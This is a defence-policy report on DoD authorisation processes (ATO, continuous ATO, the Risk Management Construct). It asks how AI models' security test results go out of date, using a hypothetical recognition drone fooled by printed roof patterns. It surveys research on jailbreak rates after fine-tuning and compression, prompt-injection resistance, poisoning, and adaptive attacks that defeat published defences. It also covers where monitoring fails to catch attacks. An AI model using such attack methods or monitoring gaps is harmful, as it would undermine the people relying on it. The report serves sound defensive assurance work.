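A continuous authorisation (cATO) depends on a steady supply of evidence instead of a renewal date. The DoD requires three competencies for it: continuous monitoring, active cyber defence (responding to attacks as they happen), and an approved form of DevSecOps, in which developers build security checks into an automated pipeline that tests and releases software.

The U.S. Army's *Army Transition to Continuous Authority to Operate* (2024) describes the service's procedure for granting a cATO. The system must already have an ordinary ATO and have reached the monitoring step, so it still needs the initial assessment. The programme must use certified development platforms and pipelines, control its releases, and monitor the running system with dashboards and alerts. The Army's chief information officer grants the cATO.

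Adoption of cATOs has been slow. The U.S. Army (2025) removed its service-wide deadline for systems to enter continuous monitoring. In April 2026 it had four approved cATO platforms, one at a command and three in programme offices, according to Federal News Network's *DoD Modernization Exchange 2026* (2026). Leo Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said the service was close to receiving full DoD approval for an Army-wide policy.

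A cATO could suit the drone's updates well. The contractor would send each model through an approved pipeline, which would run the checks and release the model if it passed, so nobody would need to assemble a new file every quarter. But a pipeline checks only what its designers included. It might verify signatures and scan code, then release a model that any printed chequerboard can fool. The programme should therefore make the pipeline run a set of simulated attacks on every version and block any that fail.

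Active cyber defence has a similar limitation. Defenders who watch the network may catch someone copying the model from the ground station. A painted truck creates no suspicious network traffic, so defenders would need an alert based on the model's output, such as the motion detector that testers used to look for backdoors.

There appear to be no public cATO criteria for AI. In July 2025 the AI guide described them as future work for the Chief Information Officer and the Chief Digital and AI Officer. A year later, the Department of War's online policy library still listed evaluation criteria only for DevSecOps. An AI programme can apply under those criteria, but it has to work out for itself what continuous evidence about a model should look like. The DoD may have unreleased drafts or internal criteria.

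### The Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct

In September 2025 the Department of War announced a broader change, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. The department criticised the existing framework for relying too much on static checklists and manual work, and promised to replace "snapshot in time" assessments with automated, continuous risk management. Systems would pass through phases for design, building, testing, onboarding and operations. Automated monitoring would begin at deployment, with dashboards and alerts showing threats in real time.

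The plan keeps more of the old framework than the announcement might suggest. A chart in the Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* assigns each of the seven existing steps to one of the new phases. For example, it places preparing, categorising and selecting controls in the design phase, authorising in onboarding, and monitoring in operations.

The announcement has systems reach initial operating capability, when a unit can first use them, during the building phase, but the chart places authorisation to operate (ATO) two phases later. The 2022 instruction requires a valid authorisation before operations begin, so the drone's programme manager should get the ATO before the first operational flight, whatever the phase is called.

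Implementation was incomplete in mid-2026. GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway* reported in June that Kirsten Davies, the DoD's Chief Information Officer, was still overhauling the framework and the ATO process. According to GovConWire, Aaron Bishop, the department's chief information security officer, said the current process reflected a "1990s mentality" and that reforms would arrive over the coming months. In July the department's policy library still listed Instruction 8510.01 and had no instruction for the Construct. Programmes should therefore follow the 2022 instruction until the DoD publishes a replacement, while preparing for more automated monitoring.

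CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Carroll's brief on the ATO process, argues that earlier reforms barely changed the first half of the process, even though that half takes the most time for companies new to defence work. Carroll recommends that once a system meets its critical controls, officials stop treating the remaining controls as a checklist and have AI red teams attack the system automatically throughout its life. Programmes would have to budget for this testing from the start.

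This proposal would cover weaknesses that monitoring misses. For the drone, an automated red team could try thousands of digital roof patterns on each new model overnight, and test flights could then use the most effective ones. According to the brief, the proposal also carries risks, since a large collection of discovered weaknesses would be dangerous in the wrong hands and staff might trust the AI's findings too readily.

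### Existing review points

The table lists the main occasions when someone already has to check a system, its model or its supplier. For CMMC, it lists only the self-assessments that remain after the suspension Wakeman reported. None of the reviews that recur on a schedule explicitly requires a new test attack on the model.

| Review point | What it checks | How often | Does it involve a new attack on the model? |
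|---|---|---|---|
| First ATO | The host system's controls, test results and remaining risk, including the model's assessment | Once, before operation | Only if the test plan includes one |
| Annual review | Whether security controls still work | At least once a year | Not required |
| Reauthorisation | Whether the present risk is acceptable | By the date in the ATO, or sooner if the risk changes | Not necessarily; cyber testing must come first, but the plan determines the attacks |
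| Review of an ATO with conditions | Progress on known weaknesses | Set by the official; within six months under the 2014 version | Only if a condition calls for one |
| Addition of a new model | Known flaws, code, origin and test evidence | With every new model, so quarterly for the drone | Not necessarily; scans do not attack the model |
| Retest after an infrastructure repair | Whether the model still works properly | After repair of a high or critical flaw | Not required |
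| Retest under Directive 3000.09 | Safety features and new operating states of a weapon | After any change to the weapon | Only if testers add one to the regression tests |
| Follow-on operational test | Fitness for use in realistic conditions | After events such as a modification or a new threat | Possibly, if the plan includes a red team |
| cATO monitoring | Controls, software releases and signs of attack | Constantly | Not required; it mainly detects real attacks |
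| CMMC | The contractor's protection of sensitive information | Self-assessment every one or three years, depending on the level, with yearly confirmation | No |

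## Why a passed test goes out of date

Under the existing reviews, the drone could fly for years after its first roof-pattern trial without being retested. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin et al., 2025), by a team mainly from the DoD's Chief Digital and AI Office, calls "periodic or event-driven revalidation" essential because an AI-enabled system's performance is likely to change after it enters service.

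Their paper supports this with reasoning, but other researchers have measured how test results go out of date. There are four main causes: the model may change, its surroundings may change, researchers may find flaws in the supporting software, and attackers may learn new methods. A programme can control changes to the model but not what people elsewhere discover, so a drone's test results can go out of date even while it is locked in a hangar.

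### The model changes

Developers retrain models on newer data, fine-tune them for particular tasks and compress them to fit small computers. Each of these changes can alter how a model behaves under attack, even if the model performs its ordinary tasks as well as before.

Gungor, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *AQUA-LLM*, tested six small, freely available language models in their original form, after compression from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers, after fine-tuning on cybersecurity questions, and after both. They wanted models that could answer these questions on modest hardware, such as a computer that interprets intrusion alerts at a power grid. An automated tool sent each version 50 or 100 prompts designed to make it help with cybercrime, and another language model judged whether the answers were harmful.

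| Version of the models | Average share of questions answered correctly | Average share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 52% |
| Compressed | About 67% | 78% |
| Fine-tuned | 97–99% | 76–84% |
| Compressed and fine-tuned | 95–98% | 65–72% |

Compression lowered the models' accuracy by about three points, which a programme might accept for a 75% cut in memory use, but the success rate of attacks rose by 26 points. Fine-tuning brought accuracy close to 100% and made the models easier to attack, although one of the two training sets contained only 116 questions. A retest of accuracy alone would have shown a slight loss after compression and a large improvement after fine-tuning, but not the loss of security in both cases.

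The tool generated new prompts for each version, so some of the difference may be due to chance, but chance alone would produce a 26-point gap between two sets of 100 prompts less than once in a thousand times. The study's reliance on a single automated judge is a more serious weakness.

Models that had undergone both changes resisted attack better than models that had only been fine-tuned, but worse than the original models. Testers therefore need to attack the version that will enter service, because they can't estimate the combined effect of two changes by adding up their separate effects.

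Fine-tuning weakened safeguards in other experiments too. In *CyberLLMInstruct*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) fine-tuned seven language models on nearly 55,000 cybersecurity examples, and all seven became less secure against every type of attack tested. Llama 3.1 8B's score for resisting prompt injection fell from 0.95 to 0.15. Some of the training examples were deliberately malicious, so a loss of security is unsurprising.

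Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can also weaken its safety guardrails. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, on ordinary tasks raised its rate of harmful answers on a safety benchmark from about 3% to 32%. Newer models may hold up better, but a contractor who fine-tunes one would need to test that.

#### Image models and routine updates

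The drone's model recognises vehicles and has no safeguards against harmful requests, so these percentages do not apply to it. Experiments on image models are more relevant. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), researchers took a model trained to resist altered images, pruned it (removed some of its parameters to make it smaller), and then fine-tuned it. Its resistance to attack deteriorated much faster than its ordinary accuracy, even when the fine-tuning included attack examples.

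*Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) reviews contradictory results on whether pruning makes models less robust, including two studies in which it made them more robust. The outcome seems to depend on which parameters developers remove, when they remove them and how they train the model. A contractor therefore cannot cite the literature to show that compressing the drone's model was safe.

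An attack designed for the full-size model can also work on a compressed version. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) found that adversarial patches, which are printed patterns like those in the drone's trial, kept high success rates against models that stored their numbers less precisely. An enemy who designed a roof pattern using a full-size copy of the drone's model could reasonably expect it to work on the compressed model too.

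Retraining is the most important change for the drone because it happens every quarter. *Alteron* (2026) presents a tool that compares successive versions of a text classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. In a pilot with four versions, including a retrained one and a smaller one trained to imitate its predecessor, the tool flagged 16 cases where behaviour had worsened. Eleven were serious enough to block a release. Retraining sometimes improved accuracy while making the model less robust to small changes in the text.

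#### Updates that improve security

A new version can also be harder to attack than the old one. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, made 15,652 automated attempts to get harmful answers from each of three Anthropic models. The success rate was 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 2.72% against Fable 5, but rose to 8.19% against Fable 5.1, a later version.

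Some of that rise may come from a stronger attacker rather than a weaker target, because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1. A programme that compares two versions of the drone's model should repeat the old attacks unchanged and also add new ones. Otherwise testers won't know whether a different result comes from the model or the red team.

Improvements are also a reason to retest. If a retest showed that the April model resisted roof patterns much better than January's, the authorising official might be able to lift a requirement that an analyst watch every video in full.

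#### Changes that the supplier does not announce

The drone's technicians know when the model changes because they load the file themselves. When a programme uses a language model on a supplier's computers, its staff may not know of a change, because the supplier can alter the model or the software that runs it while keeping the same name and network address.

In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) looked for such changes by giving 25 programming tasks to several Claude models and running each task three to five times. Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed all its tests one day, but the version it wrote the next day failed a test for safe encoding. The researchers suspected a silent change to the service. Random variation could also explain the failure, since identical prompts sometimes produced code that passed in one run and failed in another.

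Two cited cases provide better evidence. In 2025 Anthropic acknowledged three faults that had degraded its models' answers without any change visible to customers. One of them misrouted up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. An earlier study found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Security wasn't measured in either case, but both show that a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same.

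Some suppliers offer "version-pinned" access, which is supposed to provide the same model every time. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), suppliers may still change their software or hardware, and some might substitute a compressed model to save money without telling customers. Gungor and colleagues' findings on compression suggest that such a substitution could matter a great deal for security.

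Customers can look for model substitutions by tracking the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words, but only 23% of the services checked on one large marketplace provided them. Other detection methods tend to be too expensive to use routinely. A military programme could avoid most of the problem by running its own copy of the model and checking that the file has not changed.

### The surroundings change

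Drift is a growing difference between the data a model receives in use and the data it was trained on. It can come from a new season, a worn sensor or a move to another theatre. The model file stays the same, but the old test no longer represents the conditions in which the model is used.

#### A new place and a new viewpoint

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested models that identify 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images. One model, trained on images taken on sandstone and bare soil, correctly identified 96.8% of vehicles in other images from those places but 22.8% in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Random guessing would have been correct 2.5% of the time.

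To find out why, Shaya trained another copy on images with the vehicles blanked out. It still identified 75.6% of the missing vehicles in the familiar places, apparently from the ground around them, but only 6.9% in new places. A model trained on the vehicles without their backgrounds did better in new places than the one trained on whole images, but still reached only 30.8%.

The viewing angle also affected accuracy. Models trained at a single angle scored 83–89% at that angle. Average accuracy was 57% when the radar's downward angle was 15 degrees from the nearest angle in the training data, 39% at 30 degrees, and 26% at 45 degrees. The drone uses an ordinary camera, so its accuracy could drop by more or less than this, but flying higher or closer to a road would also change its view of the vehicles.

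A partial update can make a model less accurate on the targets left out of the update. In another of Shaya's experiments, models learned 30 vehicle types at both an old angle and a new one, and ten other types only at the old angle. When the angles were 45 degrees apart, the models correctly identified those ten types 9% of the time. Accuracy was 22.4% when none of the 40 types had training images at the new angle. The models assigned almost 90% of the ten types' images to one of the other 30 types, apparently because they had learned to associate the new angle with those 30.

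The drone's quarterly retraining could cause the same problem. Recent flights over a new region would supply many pictures of trucks and few of armoured vehicles. The retrained model might do well on trucks but label armoured vehicles as trucks with high confidence. Testers who looked only at overall accuracy might not notice. Shaya suggests sending an image to an analyst when it was taken from an angle far from any in the training data. The drone could check this using its own height and camera angle.

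#### A new season at the front

The clearest military evidence comes from Ukraine. Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov (2026), in *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios*, tested software that listens for small drones. The existing system from Zvook, a Ukrainian company that supplied the data, detected 93.7% of the drone recordings in a winter test but 59.9% in a spring test.

The winter and spring recordings differed in more than season. The winter ones came from combat zones and field tests, while the spring ones came only from combat zones, in places new to the system. The researchers also used the winter recordings to tune their own models, which would inflate those models' winter scores. The drop therefore reflects more than the effect of spring, and is closer to what a force would experience if it approved a detector in one set of conditions and used it in another.

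The sound of the drones changed little between winter and spring, but the background noise near the ground changed more. On a scale from 0, where the two seasons' recordings overlap, to 1, where they are completely separate, the drones scored about 0.01 and the noise scored 0.39. Some microphones were on towers 10 to 40 metres high and others were about a metre above the ground, and a model could identify which kind had made a recording from the noise alone. A new microphone could therefore put an old test result in doubt even if the enemy kept flying the same drones.

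The researchers used this knowledge to improve the detector. For their best system, they mixed background noise into the training recordings, among other changes. It detected 73.9% of the drones in the spring test, a substantial gain, but still missed about a quarter.

Poor image quality similarly affects object detection from airborne cameras. In tests for *Compositional-Degradation UAV Image Restoration* (2026), a detector found 55% of the objects in clean drone images but only 10% in degraded versions. The best image-restoration software raised this to 26%. A scratched lens or a cheaper replacement camera would probably degrade images less than the worst conditions tested, but it could still make an old test result unreliable.

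#### When drift becomes a security matter

Security agencies already treat drift as part of their job. The US National Security Agency and several partners identify data drift as one of three main areas of risk in *AI Data Security* (2025), their guidance for organisations that use AI. The other two are the data supply chain and poisoned data.

Including drift is reasonable, but not every case of it is a security problem. If snow makes the drone miss more trucks and the enemy neither caused nor exploited the loss, it is a quality problem, but it becomes a security problem when an enemy can use it. For example, an enemy commander who learned that the drone performed badly after snowfall could wait for snow before moving a convoy. An enemy could also cause such a change deliberately, for example with smoke. Vilhurin and colleagues mention the tactic of imitating other sounds to confuse an acoustic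 detector.

Retraining on recent images makes it harder to distinguish natural change from an attack. A gradual shift in the traffic on a road might be seasonal or an attempt to poison the training data, and the images alone may not be enough to tell which.

The drone's roof-pattern requirement would not reveal that the model had become worse at finding trucks, because it counts only trucks that the model would have found with plain roofs. Suppose the model finds 900 of 1,000 plain-roofed trucks in summer and 600 in snow, and patterns hide 0.5% of the trucks it would otherwise find. In snow, the model would miss 400 trucks even with plain roofs, and the patterns would hide three more. The drone would still meet its security requirement, although it would be much less useful than in summer.

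Snow might also make the model less confident about the trucks it does find, so that a smaller or cruder pattern could hide them. The summer trial would then have overstated the drone's security as well as its accuracy. A retest in snow would distinguish between these possibilities.

### Researchers find flaws in the supporting software

A scan of the drone's onboard computer or ground station covers only the flaws published by the day of the scan, so a clean result can be out of date the next day even if the drone hasn't changed.

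In *State of Exploitation 1H 2026*, the security company VulnCheck reports that the median time between a flaw's publication and its addition to a list of flaws known to be exploited fell from 120 days to 80. For 23.43% of the exploited flaws, attacks began on or before the day of publication. Even daily scanning would have been too late to prevent the first attacks on those flaws.

That percentage was slightly lower than before, so not every measure is getting worse. But other figures also suggest that attackers are moving faster. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* reports 2025 data from the security company Rapid7. The median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5.

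Rapid7's figures are much lower than VulnCheck's. The companies may count different flaws, so combining their figures would be unwise. Both sets measure how quickly attackers exploit the flaws they choose, but they leave out flaws that attackers never exploit, so they don't show how quickly a typical flaw becomes dangerous.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has responded with a directive that calls for repairs within three days in the most urgent cases, according to VulnCheck. A case is more urgent if there is evidence of attacks, if attacks could be automated, if the technical effects are serious, or if the system is exposed to the public. The agency's directives apply to civilian departments, but DoD programmes use much of the same commercial software.

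AI can also speed up the search for unknown flaws. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model found and exploited vulnerabilities in almost every piece of software the company tried it on, including several major encryption libraries. Defenders can use such a model to find and repair flaws, but they have to deliver each repair to every affected system, and an attacker may need only one that hasn't been repaired yet.

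A flaw in the drone's onboard computer is less urgent if an enemy cannot reach it. The ground station is more exposed, particularly if it exchanges data with other networks. General figures on exploitation therefore apply better to the ground station than to the aircraft.

### Attackers learn while the system stays the same

A new attack could defeat the drone even if its model and surroundings had not changed and every repair was still in place. The old test would still accurately record what the red team tried, but it would no longer be good evidence of what an enemy could do.

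*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks on language models. Most of the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence, using automated search and human testers, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

The researchers trace the difference to how developers had tested their defences. Many used a fixed collection of attacks that had worked on earlier models, or general attack software that took no account of the new defence. A defence can block every attack in such a collection and still fail against someone who studies how it works. The researchers assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, and sometimes gave them access to the inside of the model. An ordinary criminal might therefore have succeeded less often, but a state's military could have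 comparable resources.

Some of these defences were probably already weak at the first test, and a better attacker revealed it in the second. A retest that only repeats old attacks can miss such weaknesses. If testers fly the drone against the same ten roof patterns every year, it may pass every time and still be vulnerable to a new pattern that the enemy develops.

The drone's model processes images rather than text, but Nasr and colleagues describe a similar history in image recognition. Researchers regularly broke defences published at leading conferences, often with variations on simple, known attacks.

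#### The HAWK signature scheme

Attackers can also make progress against mathematical designs that experts have studied carefully. HAWK was a proposed digital signature method meant to resist attacks from future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years, but nobody had deployed it.

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure that nobody had exploited before, which halved the effective strength of the keys. HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security, and that would remove much of its appeal. Leiden University's *AI helps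 uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) acknowledged the finding and noted that the university's own researchers had helped design the scheme.

The expected work needed to recover a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. Larger keys remained impractical to attack. If the drone had used the smallest version to protect its model files, less than three days of work would have greatly weakened the claim that an enemy could not forge a signature, even though the drone itself had not changed.

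The review process did its job, which was to find weaknesses before anyone relied on the scheme. But HAWK shows that two years without a successful attack may partly reflect how scarce expert attention is. As that kind of scrutiny becomes easier to get, the same record becomes weaker evidence of security.

This affects the drone's requirements too. In the earlier example, four specialists spent a total of 80 working days searching for a reliable roof pattern without success. If new software let one enemy specialist search ten times as fast, that person could repeat the effort in eight working days. A claim about how much work an attack requires should therefore state which tools the testers used.

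An enemy can also learn from the drone itself. They might slowly discover which patterns protect their trucks by painting different ones and watching which convoys come under fire. This would be difficult, because a convoy could escape for many other reasons. Testing patterns on a copy of the model from a captured drone would be much faster, so losing one aircraft might make the test results for the whole fleet out of date.

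### Properties that last for years

Some security properties have lasted much longer. The US government adopted the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a method for keeping data secret, in 2001. It has had more scrutiny than almost any other cipher, and the full version was still unbroken when Anthropic published its results on HAWK.

Anthropic also used Claude Mythos Preview against AES, at a similar cost. The model improved an attack on a weakened version of AES-128 that uses seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but it is still impractical because the attacker would need the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages.

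Cryptographers study weakened versions of a cipher partly to judge how much safety margin the full version has. The drone's testers could similarly try patterns of two or three square metres as well as the one square metre specified in the requirement. If a new technique began to work at two square metres, the programme would have some warning that the drone might stop meeting the requirement.

Formal methods can provide even longer-lasting assurance. For example, developers might prove mathematically that the drone's flight software rejects any route that enters closed airspace. The proof covers every route, so even a cleverer attacker can't find an exception as long as the code stays the same and the proof's assumptions hold.

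The proof would not help if one of those assumptions were false, for example if the drone's map of closed airspace were out of date or a fault in the processor made the program run incorrectly. Developers also cannot prove that the recognition model always finds trucks, because nobody can write an exact specification of which pixels make up a truck.

If the contractor's retraining computers have no network connection, an attacker cannot reach them over the internet, however good the attacker's software becomes. An inspector can check this physical isolation by looking for cables and radio equipment. The isolation ends when someone adds a connection, perhaps for convenience during a repair.

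Isolation has a narrow scope, however, because it does not stop poisoned images or painted roofs.

### Which cyber properties age fastest

A passed test tends to go out of date quickly if the property it checked depends on attackers not having found something, such as a software flaw or a pattern that causes the model to make errors. It goes out of date slowly if the property depends on people and procedures, or on a mathematical problem that experts have studied for decades. If the design rules out a whole class of attacks, time alone hardly affects the result, although a modification to the system can still invalidate it immediately.

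The table applies this to the drone and to the language model that its ground station might use. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above, because nobody appears to have measured all these properties on one military system over several years.

| Cyber property | How fast it ages | What would make an old result unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| The ground station has no known serious flaws | Fast | The publication of a new flaw, possibly after attacks have begun |
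| Roof patterns hide fewer than 1% of trucks | Fast | A new model, camera, season or region, or a better method of designing patterns |
| The language model ignores instructions hidden in text | Fast | An update, including an unannounced one, or an attack adapted to its defences |
| A specialist team cannot copy the model from a captured drone within 30 days | Fairly fast | Better tools for the attackers |
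| The contractor's checks detect poisoned images | Fairly slow | New staff, suppliers or checking software, or subtler poisoning |
| The crew can restore a damaged model within six minutes | Slow | Staff turnover, lack of practice or new equipment |
| Nobody can forge the signature on a model file | Slow, but it could fail suddenly | A mathematical discovery, a stolen key or a flaw in the signing software |
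| The flight software rejects every route into closed airspace, as shown by a formal proof | Hardly at all | A change to the code, the processor or the map |
| The retraining computers have no network connection | Hardly at all | Someone connecting them |

A requirements writer can sometimes replace a property that needs frequent retesting with one that needs it less often. For example, a requirement could limit where the ground station can send data over the network, rather than depend on the language model to resist hidden instructions. The model's resistance might fail at any time, but the network limit would need checking mainly when somebody changed the network.

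The roof-pattern requirement has no such substitute. The drone could refer doubtful images to an analyst or check its camera images against a second type of sensor, and either would make it harder for an enemy to fool. But the model would still be interpreting scenes the enemy had arranged, so the programme would have to keep testing it against new patterns for as long as the drone was in service.

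## Fixed dates, change triggers or continuous monitoring

If testers must keep trying new roof patterns for as long as the drone is in service, someone has to decide when to test. The programme could set dates in advance. It could wait for a change trigger, an event such as a new model version that obliges the owner to retest. Or it could monitor the drone continuously and call in the testers only when something looks wrong.

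The clearest official support for fixed dates comes from outside defence. In its February 2026 cybersecurity guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that medical device manufacturers keep testing devices after release at regular intervals that match the risk, such as annually. Within the DoD, DOT&E has called on US Cyber Command to establish a "cadence of testing" for the systems it uses in cyber operations, because there was too little data to judge how well they would withstand an attack.

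The DoD's directive on autonomous weapons uses modifications as the trigger for retesting. The department's information security officials have emphasised continuous monitoring most. Kapusta and colleagues, most of whom work in the DoD's AI office, want all three approaches. In their framework, the owner monitors the system and reassesses it at regular intervals, after major changes, and whenever someone identifies an unanticipated risk. Each programme sets its own interval.

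### The argument for fixed dates

A programme has good reason to retest a cyber property on fixed dates only if the property can fail without any recorded change to the system, monitoring may not reveal the failure, a retest would reveal it, and finding it is worth more than the retest costs.

#### Failure without a recorded change

The HAWK signature scheme lost much of its security in less than three days although nobody had altered it. An opponent of fixed dates could answer that attackers' knowledge had changed, and that the publication of a new attack can also trigger a retest. On this view, a programme with a complete list of triggers would not need fixed dates.

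Change triggers can cover attacks that researchers publish, but an enemy who develops a better roof pattern in secret creates no event that the programme office could notice. Gradual changes are also hard to turn into triggers, because there is no particular day on which the traffic on a road becomes too different from the training images. A list of triggers can include only events that its writers foresaw and that somebody will record, and a technician who adjusts the model's confidence threshold during a busy week may not write it down.

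However, the premise is false for some properties. For example, the proof that the flight software rejects routes into closed airspace holds until someone changes the code, the processor or the map. Retesting this property every six months would waste money that the programme could spend on roof patterns.

#### Failures that monitoring misses

Supporters of monitoring can point out that it need not be limited to network traffic. The drone could carry the motion detector that testers used to look for backdoors, and the analyst could check a sample of the video. A new roof pattern would then leave evidence as soon as the enemy used it.

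But the evidence might come late. Suppose the detector and the analyst together notice one in ten of the trucks hidden under a new pattern. The enemy could hide seven trucks before the programme had an even chance of learning about it (1 − 0.9⁷ is about 52%). An enemy with a good pattern also has a reason to save it for an important convoy, and then there would be nothing to notice until that day. A retest can find the weakness before anyone exploits it. The FDA gives the same reason for testing at regular intervals.

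Better monitoring weakens this premise but doesn't remove it. If the programme noticed half of all hidden trucks, it would probably find the pattern by the second truck, and the drone would need fewer retests.

#### Whether a retest would find the failure

The third premise is the most doubtful. Bertuca (2025) reported in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* that the Pentagon's testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against new technologies, including AI and cyber attacks. According to ExecutiveGov, the Pentagon's test office had already found a continuing gap between its red teams and the most advanced attackers after more than 50 cyber assessments in fiscal 2018. The drone could therefore pass every retest and still be vulnerable to an enemy better than the red team.

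To find a new weakness in a retest, the red team must know the technique or invent something similar, then run enough trials for the weakness to show. Suppose a new technique hides 3% of trucks. A hundred passes with it would produce at least one escape about 95% of the time, which would be a reason to test further. If the red team has a 60% chance of coming up with the technique, the retest has about a 57% chance of finding the weakness. More flights could raise that figure only to 60%, so a better red team would improve it more.

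The drone's requirement covers every printed pattern of up to one square metre, so the red team can show that the drone fails it by finding any one pattern that works reliably, even if the enemy would use a different one. Fixing the model is harder, because training it to resist the red team's pattern may not protect it against the enemy's.

#### Whether the benefit exceeds the cost

Test ranges and people who can attack a model are scarce, so retesting the drone may delay the first test of another system. The money might also do more good if spent on fixing the ground station's ordinary weaknesses. These are good objections to retesting, and whether they outweigh its benefits depends on how much harm an undetected failure would do.

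Suppose that an effective new attack arrives once every two years on average and that each year of undetected exposure costs $5 million. Without a retest, the drone would be exposed for an average of about 17 months over three years. A single retest at the halfway point that was certain to catch the failure would reduce that to about 11 months and save $2.8 million. Even a retest with only a 10% chance of catching the failure would save about $280,000 on average, more than the $200,000 it might cost.

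For a model that orders spare parts, a year of exposure might cost only $100,000. The same retest would then save at most $56,000, and the programme would do better without it. The fourth premise therefore supports fixed dates only for systems whose failure would do serious harm.

### Retesting only after a change

With change triggers, testing goes to the systems whose old evidence is most likely to be wrong, and testers can use the type of change to decide what to test. If the contractor has compressed the model, for example, the red team can concentrate on attacks that compression tends to make easier. A programme that tests on fixed dates might spend $200,000 in March on a system that has not changed since January.

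The weakness of this policy is that it gives the least testing to systems that change the least. If the contractor stopped delivering new models and the drone flew with the same one for five years, it might not be retested in that time, even though the enemy would have had five years to study the model.

Fully retesting a system after every change can be impractical when it changes constantly. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) describes a "lifecycle paradox" in which the body of a military platform may stay the same for decades while its software changes over weeks or months and its AI models within hours. If a drone received a new model every day and a full retest took a week, testers would never finish with one version before the next replaced it. The programme could run a short automated test on every version and save the full retest for larger changes, but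 someone would have to decide which changes are large enough to need it.

That decision creates a conflict of interest. The programme manager pays for retests and is under pressure to deliver updates on time, and is therefore tempted to call a change minor. Agreeing the list of triggers with the authorising official beforehand reduces the temptation, but borderline cases will still leave more room for argument than a fixed date does.

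### Relying on continuous monitoring

The Department of Defense made its case for monitoring in *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022), a memo signed by David McKeown, then its senior information security officer. McKeown wrote that the department focused on obtaining authorisations and fell short in monitoring risk afterwards. A system could therefore pass its assessment and receive little attention until its authorisation expired.

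McKeown's remedy was a continuous authorisation with no expiry date, which lasts as long as the system maintains the required real-time view of its risk. The DoD can revoke it if monitoring or an outside assessment shows poor security, if officials become less willing to accept risk, or if careless practice leads to an incident. Scanning for flaws and repairing them does not count as active cyber defence under the memo.

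Officials made a similar case for the Risk Management Construct in September 2025. Katie Arrington, then performing the duties of chief information officer, called it a "cultural shift", according to The Dallas Express.

Continuous monitoring is faster than retesting on fixed dates or after changes. If someone starts copying the model from a server, an alert can reach the defenders within minutes, whereas a retest three months later might find no trace. Monitoring is also the only one of the three policies that observes the real enemy rather than a red team imitating it.

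Monitoring shows only what is happening in a system, so a test is needed to show what could happen. The Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria*, its most developed policy on monitoring, requires both. A programme that wants a continuous authorisation needs automated alerts with approved thresholds. If a problem exceeds a threshold, security staff can start a review, and the chief information security officer may revoke the authorisation. The system can then return to its ordinary authority to operate if the previous authorising official agrees. The criteria also set a fixed schedule for penetration testing by a qualified third party, with a test required within 90 days and every year after that.

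The annual test covers the environments where developers build the software and where it runs. For the drone, that should include the retraining computers and the ground station. The requirement does not specifically call for attacks on a trained model, so an outside team could complete the test without trying printed roof patterns against the drone's model. The Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct Strategic Tenets* also list testing based on real threats alongside continuous monitoring, but set no interval for the testing.

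The table shows how each policy would deal with some of the drone's possible problems.

| Problem | Fixed dates | Change triggers | Continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The April model is easier to fool than January's | Found at the next date | Found before the model enters service | Found only after some failures, if at all |
| An enemy secretly develops a better roof pattern | Found if the red team invents a similar one | Not found | Found only after the enemy uses it, if at all |
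| A researcher publishes a better pattern | Found at the next date, if testers include it | Found soon, if publication is a trigger | Not found |
| Someone copies the model from the contractor's server | Not found | Not found | Probably found |
| A technician changes a setting without recording it | Found at the next date, if it affects the result | Not found | Found quickly, if the software checks settings |
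| The roads gradually change with the season | Found if a date falls in the right season | Found only if a new season is a trigger | Probably found, if the software tracks the images |

None of the three approaches covers every property in the table, which supports the mixed policy of Kapusta and colleagues. But the programme doesn't have to apply all three to every property. A change trigger is enough for the airspace proof, and the programme can rely mainly on monitoring to protect against theft from the server. The roof-pattern requirement needs a change trigger to cover new models and fixed dates to cover new attacks.

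### What a renewed certificate adds

Recertification is separate from retesting, because a programme can retest a system without renewing its certificate and can sometimes do the reverse. Renewing a certificate without a new test extends the expiry date but adds no test evidence. If a certifying body reviewed the drone's paperwork in 2029 and renewed a certificate based on a 2026 trial, the renewal would not show how the model responds to the patterns of 2029.

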